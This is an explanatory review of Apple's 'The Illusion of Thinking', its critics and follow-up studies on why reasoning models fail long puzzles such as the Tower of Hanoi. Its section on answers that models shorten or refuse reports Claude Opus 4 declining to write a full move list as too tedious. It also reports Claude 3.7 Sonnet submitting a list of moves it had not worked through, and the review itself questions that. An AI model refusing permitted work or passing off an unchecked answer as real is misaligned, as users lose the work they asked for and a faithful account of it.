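# Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" and the dispute over whether reasoning models reason

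## What the Apple researchers tested and what they found

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of AI models that write out long stretches of working before they answer. They gave the models four puzzles, made the puzzles larger step by step, and found that past a certain size the models stopped solving them altogether. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized neural networks since the 1990s, called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs" in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* Others thought the test was at fault. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply that Anthropic's model Claude Opus largely wrote, concludes that the results do not support claims about fundamental limits on reasoning, because the scoring could not distinguish a model that fails to reason from one that reaches its output limit.

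### Reasoning models, and why the team distrusted mathematics tests

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict text. It writes its answer one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Models do better on hard problems when they write down intermediate steps first, so developers began training some of them to do this at length. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model, or a "large reasoning model" (LRM) in Apple's paper. The text it writes before its final answer is its reasoning trace.

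By early 2025, reasoning models had made large gains on mathematics and coding tests, and the Apple team wanted to know why. The training might have taught the models to reason better, or they might have scored higher simply because they used far more tokens per question or had seen more problems like those in the tests.

Shojaee and colleagues controlled for the extra tokens that reasoning models use by pairing each one with a standard LLM from the same family and giving both the same total number of tokens. A standard LLM writes short answers, so it can make many attempts with the tokens a reasoning model uses for one long trace. The score was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. On MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics problems, the two kinds of model scored about the same. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a three-hour, 15-question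 exam for strong school students, the reasoning models scored slightly higher. Their lead was larger on the 2025 AIME.

That pattern has two possible explanations. The 2025 questions may have been harder, bringing out a real advantage of long reasoning. Or the older questions and their answers may have been in the models' training data (a problem known as contamination), and a model that has already seen an answer can produce it with little reasoning. Human scores count against the first explanation. The models did worse in 2025, but human contestants did better, averaging 6.16 and 6.24 out of 15 on that year's two exams, compared with 5.89 and 5.45 on the two in 2024. The Apple team suggested only "some degree of data contamination", and that caution is right because a different group of students sits the exam each year.

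Better evidence comes from Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), who in *MathArena* test models on competitions within days of the event. They plotted each model's 2024 score against its 2025 score and drew a line through the scores that human contestants of equal rank got in the two years. A model with no special knowledge of the 2024 questions should land near the line. On the AIME, many models landed above it, often by 10–20%, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, by about 40%. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest, as one would expect if famous questions leak more. Even the 2025 AIME was not entirely new, since the researchers found eight of its problems online in similar form, though mostly the easier ones.

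So the worry about mathematics tests was well founded. The Apple team also complained that nobody can make a competition problem one step harder without changing anything else about it.

### The four puzzles

Puzzles let the experimenter choose the problem size N, state all the rules in the prompt, and check every move with a program. It is more doubtful that they avoid contamination, which Shojaee and colleagues list among their advantages. The Tower of Hanoi is a common exercise in programming courses, and the team later wrote that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the models' training data.

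In the **Tower of Hanoi**, N disks of different sizes are stacked on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to rebuild the stack on the third peg. Each move shifts the top disk of one peg to another peg, and no disk may ever rest on a smaller one. To get the largest disk across, the solver first moves the N − 1 smaller disks to the second peg, then moves the largest disk to the third, and finally moves the smaller disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 31 for five, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

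The models had to write each move as three numbers: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it lands on, with the pegs numbered 0, 1 and 2. Here is the full solution for three disks, with the position after each move (disks listed from bottom to top):

| Move | Disk, from, to | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | 1, 0, 2 | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 0, 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
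| 3 | 1, 2, 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | 3, 0, 2 | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2, 1, 2 | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1, 0, 2 | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

A simulator, a small program that keeps track of the pegs, goes through the list of moves in order. At each move it checks that both peg numbers exist, that the source peg has a disk on it, that the named disk is the top one, and that the disk will not land on a smaller one. If the move passes all four checks, the simulator updates the position. After the last move it compares the position with the goal. If a model had written 2, 0, 2 as its second move, disk 2 would land on disk 1, so the simulator would record a failure at move 2 and the answer would count as wrong regardless of the later moves. A solution longer than the shortest one still passes if every move is legal and the final position matches the goal.

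In **Checker Jumping**, N red checkers start on the left of a row and N blue ones on the right, with one empty square between them. The two colours must swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump over one checker of the other colour to reach it, but it can never move backward. The solution takes (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves. Every red checker must pass every blue one, which takes N^2 jumps of two squares each. Since the 2N checkers must travel N + 1 squares each, 2N single-square slides remain. The puzzle therefore takes 3 moves with one checker of each colour and 24 with four of each.

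**River Crossing.** N actors and their N agents need to cross a river in a boat that cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too, and this applies on both banks and in the boat. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more. Two pairs can cross in 5 trips and three pairs in 11, and the number of trips goes up roughly in line with N. (Some of the larger versions that Apple first used turned out to have no solution.)

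In **Blocks World**, lettered blocks start in two stacks, with a third space empty. The solver must rebuild them into one stack in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack each time. With four blocks, B starts on A and D starts on C, and the goal is a single stack that reads D, B, C, A from the bottom. The Apple team always chose goals that interleave the two starting stacks, so the solver has to take both apart completely. Solution length again grows roughly in proportion to N, the number of blocks.

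### How the experiment worked

The researchers mainly compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and off. They also compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Outsiders can read the reasoning traces of these models but not those of OpenAI's o3-mini, so the team used o3-mini, at its medium and high settings, only for analyses that required just accuracy and the number of thinking tokens. Some of the tests also included a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1.

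Each model got 25 tries at each size of each puzzle. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per response. The prompt gave the rules and a small worked example, and asked for the complete list of moves in both the trace and the final answer. The models could not write and run a program to solve the puzzles. A filter removed responses that did not follow the requested format, and the simulator marked the rest. It gave no partial credit, so an answer with 254 legal moves and one illegal move scored the same as no answer.

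If a model solves 20 of 25 tries, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from the low 60s to the low 90s in percent, so small differences in the middle of the charts mean little. If it solves none, its true rate is very probably below about 12%. The evidence for the collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the decline before it. The filter complicates these estimates, since figures such as the 18.2% that the team reports for R1 on eight disks cannot come from a whole number of successes out of 25.

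### Three ranges of difficulty

On the easiest puzzles, the standard LLMs did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used far fewer tokens. Shojaee and colleagues write in the abstract that the standard models outperformed the reasoning models, but in the results section they call the standard models' performance "comparable to, or even better than" that of the reasoning models. On medium-sized puzzles, long reasoning gave the reasoning models a clear lead. On the largest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. The same pattern held when the researchers matched token budgets and used pass@k, so neither extra attempts for the standard models nor long reasoning traces prevented failure on the largest puzzles.

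The results on mid-sized puzzles deserve more attention than they got in the dispute. The reasoning models still solved puzzles at sizes where their standard counterparts had already failed, and a program checked every step. These results are evidence that the extra training helped, and cleaner evidence than the mathematics scores.

### The accuracy collapse

As the puzzles grew, the accuracy of every reasoning model in the study slipped, then dropped to zero or close to it and stayed there. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect at five disks. Its accuracy at seven was under 80%, by Marcus's reading of Apple's chart, and at eight it solved almost none of the puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% at eight disks and none at nine.

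The other puzzles broke the models at very different solution lengths:

| Puzzle | Size at which reasoning models had collapsed | Shortest solution at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 or 9 disks | 255 or 511 moves |
| Checker Jumping | about 4 checkers of each colour | 24 moves |
| River Crossing | about 3 pairs | 11 moves |
| Blocks World | 30 blocks (DeepSeek-R1 was at 44.1% with 4) | grows roughly in line with N |

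A model that could get through more than a hundred moves of the Tower of Hanoi failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes eleven boat trips. The number of moves alone cannot explain this. The team thinks the size of the search space cannot explain it either, because River Crossing's is much smaller at these puzzle sizes. They guess that the web has few worked examples of River Crossing with three or more pairs, so the models saw little of it in training. If so, the horizontal axis of Apple's charts measures difficulty only within one puzzle, and Shojaee and colleagues say in the later version that this is what they intend.

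The team also tried putting a solving algorithm in the prompt, which left the collapse at about the same sizes.

### Thinking tokens that rise and then fall

The researchers measured effort as the number of tokens in the trace. As one would expect, the traces at first grew longer as the puzzles got bigger. The oddest result was that they began to get shorter close to the size at which accuracy collapsed. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In most cases the models stopped well below their output limit.

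Shojaee and colleagues take this to suggest a "fundamental" limit on how reasoning models scale their thinking with the difficulty of a problem. The token counts are easy to accept, but this interpretation is harder to accept on this evidence, because a shorter trace has more than one possible cause. A model may have lost track of the problem. It may also have learned in training to avoid enormous outputs, and have cut the work short once it had written that the answer would run to a thousand lines. Token counts can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to read the traces.

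### Where correct solutions appear in the traces

The team did examine the traces, but for a different purpose and only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The prompt asked for complete move lists during the thinking as well as at the end, so a program could extract every candidate solution from a trace, check it in the simulator, and record how far into the trace it appeared.

On small puzzles, the model tended to find the correct solution early and then write down wrong ones, a pattern other researchers had already named "overthinking". On medium puzzles, it wrote down wrong solutions first and found the correct one late. On large puzzles, it found no correct solution, and often settled on an early wrong answer and spent its remaining tokens exploring around it. In the Tower of Hanoi, small meant one to four disks, medium five to seven, and large eight or more.

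In one example of overthinking, from a trace in the paper's appendix, Claude found the three-move solution to the two-disk puzzle at once and then repeated it six times. Some of the rechecking was about how the prompt wrote the goal position, which the trace describes as a possible typo, so the prompt's wording was partly responsible. This kind of repetition doesn't affect the statistics, because the program counted each distinct move list once. The charts show a slightly more worrying problem, where a model leaves a correct list for different, incorrect ones.

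In another trace, Claude had to get two pairs across the river. It rejected several legal positions as violations, then missed a real violation on its third trip and declared the plan correct. This failure is harder to excuse because the standard prompt for that puzzle includes a valid five-trip answer for two pairs as its worked example, so a model could have passed by copying it.

### What the authors concluded

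The results above are counts of solved puzzles and tokens, and positions in a text. From these, "The Illusion of Thinking" concludes that reasoning models fail to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity, and that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". This is a claim about a whole way of building AI, based on a handful of models and four puzzles. It depends on two assumptions that the experiments do not test: that failing to write out a long correct list of moves is a failure of reasoning, and that the failure belongs to the approach and would not go away with the next round of training.

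"The Illusion of Thinking" acknowledges some of its limitations. Puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning and may not resemble real-world problems or ones that depend on knowledge. The researchers could use most of the leading models only through the companies' interfaces, so they could not examine the models' internals. Their method also needs a simulator that can judge each step as right or wrong, which many subjects do not allow.

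The researchers also softened some of the wording when they revised the paper in November 2025, partly in reply to critics. The June text, as quoted in InfoQ's *Apple's Illusion of Thinking Paper Explores Limits of Large Reasoning Models*, said the findings revealed "fundamental limitations in current models". The revision changed that phrase to "several strengths and limitations" but kept the sentence about fundamental barriers. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted *The Illusion of Thinking* after peer review for its 2025 meeting and published it in the proceedings. The researchers did not test newer systems for the revision, so the puzzle sizes at which accuracy collapsed apply to models released in early 2025 or before.

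## Whether the test was sound: impossible puzzles and very long answers

Critics found faults in Apple's test within days. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and some of the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models to write. Models also broke off or refused to write answers that they had room for, and critics doubted that the number of moves in a solution is a good measure of difficulty. Alex Lawsen made all four complaints in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus and also titled *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*. He meant it as a joke, but one of its objections is plainly correct.

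### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Apple gave every River Crossing puzzle with four or more pairs a boat that holds three people. That boat can get at most five pairs across, so the puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution. A boat for two can get at most three pairs across, and a boat for four or more can get any number across.

A boat for three can take at most five pairs across. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. To keep it that way, the boat can carry only one pair per trip, and a pair also has to bring it back, so the number of pairs on the far bank never grows. The only way to finish is to send all the remaining agents over in one trip, at most three of them, and let their actors follow. The first agents to cross also came in one boatload, so at most three pairs were on the far bank,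 and one of them had to row back. That leaves two pairs across and room for three more agents, for a total of five pairs. A boat for four doesn't have this limit because it can take two pairs over and bring one back.

Apple's team marked every attempt at these impossible puzzles as a failure. Lawsen writes that models got zeros for correctly recognizing that there was no solution, but cites no output in which a model did so. His objection does not depend on such an example, because we can learn nothing about a model from a score of zero on an impossible puzzle. We can also learn very little about how models respond to harder problems from a short reasoning trace on an impossible one.

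In the November revision, Shojaee and colleagues limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They attribute the change to a shift in "puzzle dynamics", a euphemism for the larger puzzles being impossible. They correctly point out that the models were already failing at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 trips. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually made its first illegal move there at about the fourth trip. Including impossible puzzles therefore invalidated part of one chart, but the collapse on River Crossing happened at a solvable size. It was still careless, because the team already had a simulator and a short program could have tried every possible crossing.

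### How many tokens the answers need

The Tower of Hanoi has a solution at every size, but on large towers it gets very long. Lawsen used OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to estimate that one move takes about 10 tokens. Multiplying that by the 2^N − 1 moves gives the length of the final list:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
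| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

With 13 or more disks, the list of moves doesn't fit within the token limit, so a model would fail however well it reasoned. With 12 disks, a model would run out of tokens if it wrote the list once in its reasoning, as the prompt asked, and again in its answer. Shojaee and colleagues removed the sizes above 12 disks when they revised the paper, which fixes nearly all of this problem.

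But the output limit can't explain the collapse, which came at eight or nine disks. The eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, so at a rough estimate of 10 tokens per move, a model could write it out 25 times before reaching 64,000 tokens. Claude and DeepSeek models split text into tokens differently, but even at 20 tokens per move the solution would need only about 5,100. The answers to the other puzzles are shorter still at the sizes where models failed. Removing the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles shortens the flat line at zero in Apple's chart but doesn't change where it starts.

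### The joke that passed for a refutation

The first version of Lawsen's paper did blame the output limit for the collapse. It assumed that a model had to write out the complete list of moves so far at every step. The model would then write one move, then two, then three, and so on up to the full M = 2^N − 1 moves. At 10 tokens per move, the total is

10 × M(M + 1)/2 ≈ 5 × (2^N)^2 tokens.

Under this assumption, each extra disk multiplies the total number of tokens by about four. Six disks need about 20,000 tokens and seven need about 81,000, so a limit of 64,000 falls between six and seven disks, just below the size at which the models collapsed. This would have been a strong objection if the assumption had been right.

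The quadratic assumption was wrong. Several readers told Lawsen that on large puzzles the models went straight to the final list of moves. Apple's results also rule the assumption out. Shojaee and colleagues report that models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take around 100 moves. A seven-disk puzzle takes 127 moves, and if the assumption were right, no model could have solved one within the token limit.

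The corrected version counts only the final list, which moves the limit to 12 or 13 disks and removes the paper's main explanation of the collapse. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes "well before these theoretical limits" but says that the overall conclusion "remains unchanged", now arguing that models stop writing early. Keeping the conclusion so easily after losing its main argument is a reason to be suspicious of it. According to a footnote, a human reader of the draft suggested the quadratic assumption, and Claude's first version of the section had assumed linear growth.

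Lawsen, who worked on AI grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, had not expected anyone to check the paper this closely. The paper listed Claude Opus as first author, under the name C. Opus, until Lawsen removed the name because the preprint server does not allow AI authors. Lawsen explained this in a newsletter post, "When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral", which is listed in Reletter's *Speculative Decoding*, a directory page for the newsletter. Kellogg (2025) quotes the post's central passage in *Bluesky Thread*. A researcher had told Lawsen that reviewers regularly see conference submissions of about this quality, so what Lawsen had "intended as obvious satire" looked to many people like ordinary research. Lawsen wrote that going viral was "kind of scary", a line that the technology news site The Decoder also quotes.

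By then Lawsen's reply had spread widely. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* presented it as a new paper with a reasoning model as co-author. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called it an "error-ridden joke" and mocked people still sharing it. Five months later, Hongsup Shin described the reply as the work of Anthropic researchers in a write-up of the Austin ML Journal Club's discussion of Apple's paper. Shin published a correction six days later, after a colleague at Anthropic pointed out the mistake.

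Marcus was right about the errors in the rebuttal. Its River Crossing objection is correct and its quadratic calculation is wrong, regardless of who wrote it or whether it was written as a joke.

### Answers that models shorten or refuse to write

Lawsen's second explanation is that models stop before they have to. The paper's only evidence for this is an output that a Twitter user, @scaling01, got when rerunning the Tower of Hanoi test: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

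Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI models can do, provided better evidence by rerunning the test and reading the outputs. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens to do by hand and gave the correct algorithm. It then wrote an incorrect list of moves in the required format, without having worked through them. Claude Opus 4, a newer model, regularly refused to attempt the full list when Chan gave it the puzzle in Anthropic's chat app. It called the ten-disk version "extremely tedious and error prone".

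If a model declined to solve a puzzle but still wrote a list of moves, Apple's scoring treated it as an honest attempt that failed, because the list was in the right format but contained an illegal move. Outright refusals had no list, so the format filter may have removed them before they reached the simulator. The complaint that Apple marked models down for declining is therefore strongest for refusals that included a list.

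This behaviour could also explain why thinking tokens fall near the collapse. If a model gives up more often, its average token count can fall, which looks like falling effort, even as its full attempts get longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full attempt takes 20,000 tokens, giving up takes 3,000, and the model gives up on one puzzle in ten. The average is 18,300 tokens. If a full attempt at a larger puzzle takes 30,000 tokens but the model gives up on eight in ten, the average drops to 8,400.

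If this is what happened, individual runs at the larger sizes should differ enormously in length, and Apple's plots of single runs roughly fit that. Shin noticed that some attempts failed after very few tokens while others used huge numbers before failing, and rightly complained that Apple never describes what the short traces contain. Someone could count how many traces at each size include a statement that the list would be too long.

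Shojaee and colleagues point out that the models left tokens unused, which is good evidence that they didn't run out of room. But this doesn't rebut Chan, who argues that the models stopped early with plenty of room left.

Chan calls the shorter traces "evidence of good judgment on the part of the models", in a passage that The Decoder quotes. This is only half right, because it is good judgment to give the algorithm and warn that a thousand moves written out by hand would probably contain a mistake, but not to then present a wrong list as the answer.

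The bigger problem with this objection is that the model's accuracy fell before it started giving up. Chan saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet give up from nine disks, but in Apple's tests its accuracy had already slipped at seven and was close to zero at eight, where the first mistake typically came around move 50. Chan also gives no counts, so it's hard to say how often the model gave up even at nine. Reluctance to write long lists probably explains many of the zeros on the largest towers and at least part of the fall in tokens, but it doesn't explain the collapse itself or the failures on a River Crossing puzzle with 11 trips.

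### Solution length as a measure of difficulty

It is surprising that a model can write a hundred correct Tower of Hanoi moves but fail a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 only if every move is equally hard. Lawsen objects that measuring difficulty by solution length confuses the work of carrying out a solution with the work of finding it. The Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule: move the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve it, and repeat. (The direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even.) Anyone who knows the rule never has to plan ahead, so even a thousand moves take only care and patience. In River Crossing, the solver has to work out who should row back, and a choice that looks like progress can lead to a dead end.

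The objection is sound, but the numbers supporting it are questionable. Lawsen's table lists a "branching factor" of 1 for the Tower of Hanoi, meaning one option per move, but a position can have three legal moves, and there is only one option for someone who already knows the rule. In the same table, the options in Blocks World grow with the square of the number of blocks. Apple's version has three places to put blocks, so there are never more than six legal moves, however many blocks there are.

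River Crossing has also been called harder than it is. The first version of Lawsen's paper described it as NP-hard, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, and Shin makes the same claim. Chan doubted that this holds for this version of the puzzle, and the counting argument above supports that doubt. If you ignore which pair is which, there are so few kinds of safe position that a computer can check them all almost instantly. Lawsen's corrected table leaves River Crossing out.

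In the revision, Shojaee and colleagues make a fair reply to the complexity argument. They say that complexity theory describes how difficulty grows as puzzles become very large, so it cannot explain a failure at three pairs. Their point that River Crossing has a smaller search space than the Tower of Hanoi is less convincing, because a model that has learned the Tower of Hanoi rule doesn't need to search for its moves.

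Chan also disputed Apple's guess that the web has few worked examples of River Crossing. Solutions for three pairs are easy to find, including on Wikipedia, under older names such as "missionaries and cannibals" and "jealous husbands". The models seemed to do much better when the puzzle had one of those names. So Apple was probably wrong that examples are scarce, but, as Chan said, the improvement is also some of the best evidence for Apple's broader suspicion that models rely on remembered solutions.

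Shin raises a related problem with Apple's easy, medium and hard ranges, which seem to be based on the models' own scores rather than a separate measure of difficulty. If "hard" means the puzzle sizes at which the models fail, it can't explain why they fail there. The ranges still summarize the results reasonably well.

The wording of the Blocks World prompt was also a problem. In June, as Lawsen quotes the prompt, Apple asked for "the minimum sequence of moves", but the simulator accepted any legal solution. In general, a nearly shortest solution to a block puzzle is quick to find, but finding the shortest is NP-hard. A model that took the prompt literally might have spent its effort on a harder problem than the one Apple was marking. An earlier version of Apple's appendix has the same wording for Checker Jumping, where it makes no difference because checkers can't move backward and every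 solution therefore has the same length. In the revised prompts, Shojaee and colleagues ask only for a sequence of moves, although their main text still describes the aim of Blocks World as finding the minimum number.

The word "minimum" in the prompt was a flaw, but it probably didn't cause the collapse on Blocks World. Apple's block puzzles all follow one pattern, and a simple method solves them in 2N − 1 moves. It moves all but the bottom block of the first stack onto the second stack, moves that bottom block to the empty third position, and puts the others back on top of it. It then builds the goal by taking blocks alternately from the second and third stacks. With 30 blocks this takes 59 moves, and a model that had found the method could have written out the moves without establishing that no shorter solution existed. Running the same models with and without the word "minimum" would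 show how much it lowered their scores.

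## Why models fail on long solutions

A model can fail a long puzzle because it doesn't know the method, or because it knows the method but makes a mistake carrying it out. Apple's scoring doesn't distinguish between the two. For the Tower of Hanoi, unlike River Crossing, most of the evidence points to mistakes in execution, although the simplest explanation of those mistakes doesn't fit all of Apple's numbers.

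### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, and a mistake on one move has no effect on the others. The chance of getting T moves right in a row is p^T. With p = 99.73%, or about one mistake in 370 moves, the Tower of Hanoi would go like this:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 92% |
| 6 | 63 | 84% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
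| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. On a chart, this looks like a collapse, even though the model is just as reliable on each move at ten disks as at five.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), researchers at Pfizer, complained in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that Apple never compared its results with this baseline. The complaint is fair, and the result of the comparison differs by model.

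DeepSeek-R1's results fit the baseline. R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, from which the baseline predicts a success rate of about 3% at nine disks. At that rate, a model would solve none of 25 puzzles about 47% of the time, so R1's zero at nine disks is unsurprising.

A constant error rate doesn't explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. Its success rate of just under 80% at seven disks implies about one mistake in 570 moves. At that rate, it should have solved about 64% of eight-disk puzzles, or 16 in 25 tries, but it solved almost none. Chance can't explain a gap that large, so Claude must have made mistakes much more often on the larger tower.

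Small slips explain even less of the failures on River Crossing. If Claude's true success rate with three pairs was 12% or lower, it got more than one trip in six wrong, about a hundred times its error rate on the seven-disk tower. A model that fails this often is choosing bad moves or misapplying the rules, as Claude did in the trace where it rejected legal positions.

### Where the first mistakes come

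Apple's simulator also recorded the first illegal move in each answer. With 8 disks, the error typically came around move 40 or 50 (the revised paper gives both figures), and with 10 disks it came around move 100. With 12 disks, Claude sometimes failed before move 50.

The first 127 moves of the shortest eight-disk solution move the top seven disks to the middle peg, which is the seven-disk puzzle with a different destination. Claude could usually solve that puzzle when it was the whole task, but when it was the first half of a larger task, Claude typically made a mistake less than halfway through. The number of moves it had already written can't explain this, so the larger task must have changed how it worked from early on. It may have worked less carefully when a long answer lay ahead. Lawrence Chan saw an extreme form of this at nine or more disks, where Claude wrote out lists without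 working through them.

Shojaee and colleagues argue that a model with a consistent method shouldn't fail before move 50 with 12 disks after getting through more than 100 moves with 10. But random slips can produce this pattern. If a model has a 1% chance of getting each move wrong, 39% of its attempts will fail within the first 50 moves and 37% will get past move 100.

The Apple team also tested whether randomness in the models' output caused the collapse. A language model normally picks each token by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse at temperature zero, failing at eight disks and at four blocks in Blocks World, both of which it had sometimes solved with random draws.

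This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out compounding error. The most probable token can be wrong, and a longer solution gives the model more chances to make an error. Repeated runs at temperature zero are also nearly identical, so 25 runs on the same puzzle are little more informative than one.

### Giving the model the method

In a more direct test, Shojaee and colleagues told the models how to solve the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping by adding pseudocode, an outline of a program, to the prompts. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less work than finding one, but accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it.

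The pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi probably gave the models no new information. In one of Apple's published traces, Claude recites the standard method for a puzzle with only two disks. The models therefore seem to fail at execution, and Shojaee and colleagues partly agree, describing the failure as a limitation in carrying out logical steps.

"The Illusion of Thinking" used Checker Jumping to answer the objection that models already know the Tower of Hanoi. The pseudocode for Checker Jumping describes a backtracking search, which tries moving each checker forward, continues from the new position, and goes back after reaching a dead end. This is easy for a computer but very laborious to write out by hand. The model still had to find the solution, so the test doesn't isolate its ability to carry out given steps.

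Checker Jumping has a direct strategy. In the experiments for *LEAD* (2026), the prompt gives the optimal strategy for both puzzles, and the model must write the position after every move. The researchers can then tell a bad move from a good move recorded wrongly.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) ran a cleaner test on the Tower of Hanoi. They kept the number of disks at ten and varied only how many moves the model had to write, usually with 200 attempts at each length. They shuffled the disk labels so that a memorized list would be useless, and told the model how to work out which disk to move. It had to write the move number in binary and count from the right to the first 1, whose position gives the disk's rank from smallest to largest. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and the first 1 from the right is in third place, so the third-smallest disk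 moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all became less accurate as the list got longer, with the same kind of collapse that Apple found.

Raju and Netrapalli think the cause lies in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. Small errors in attention build up over a long stretch of similar tokens until a wrong token wins. These errors are related to each other, so p^T fits the data poorly. Their own formula has two adjustable numbers: r, the amount of noise, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, the chance of getting a task of length c right is

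1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

This curve stays near 100% for short tasks and then drops quickly. If it passes through 80% at 127 moves, it gives 33% at 255, compared with 64% for a constant error rate. The 33% figure is closer to Claude's result on eight disks but still well above it.

The experiment is better evidence that models fail at execution than that this particular mechanism is the cause, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many smooth declines. The formula also did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all until the researchers prescribed a method of adding.

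*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simple addition instead of puzzles. Each model received a list of common words with a number attached to each, and was then given words from the list one at a time. It had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or recall from training. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first.

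The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. A rising error rate would make accuracy fall faster than p^T predicts. But Qwen3 models in thinking mode didn't have this problem, and the models that collapsed in Apple's tests were reasoning models. The Qwen3 models started each turn with a fresh trace, though, whereas Apple's models worked through the whole task in one response, so earlier mistakes might still cause later ones within a single long trace.

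Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in one response while still getting the total right at least 80% of the time. The last column converts their results into a constant error rate, which is only a rough guide:

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
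| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Models released within months of each other break down at very different points, which counts against treating the puzzle sizes in Apple's charts as signs of a fixed barrier. However, adding numbers is only loosely comparable to solving these puzzles, because a model can add numbers in any order, while each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the position left by the previous move.

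### One move at a time

If long solutions fail because errors accumulate, splitting the work into short pieces might help. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

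They conclude that the difficulty comes from the puzzle's structure and not from the length of the output. Each response was short, which is good evidence that output length isn't the cause, but it doesn't follow that the structure is. A mistake in any piece ended the whole run, so an eight-disk puzzle still required 255 correct moves in a row. Splitting the task without correcting mistakes doesn't change how the chance of failure grows with the number of moves.

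In another version, two copies of the model took turns and did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. In most trials the pair kept making legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. The models had lost track of the plan rather than made careless slips, although on a puzzle this small the turn-taking itself may be at fault.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) added the missing error correction in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, and made all 1,048,575 moves of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi correctly. Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the method, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. For each move, a program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away answers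 that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were wrong more often.

The voting does most of the work. If a single answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree with each other, the right one gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

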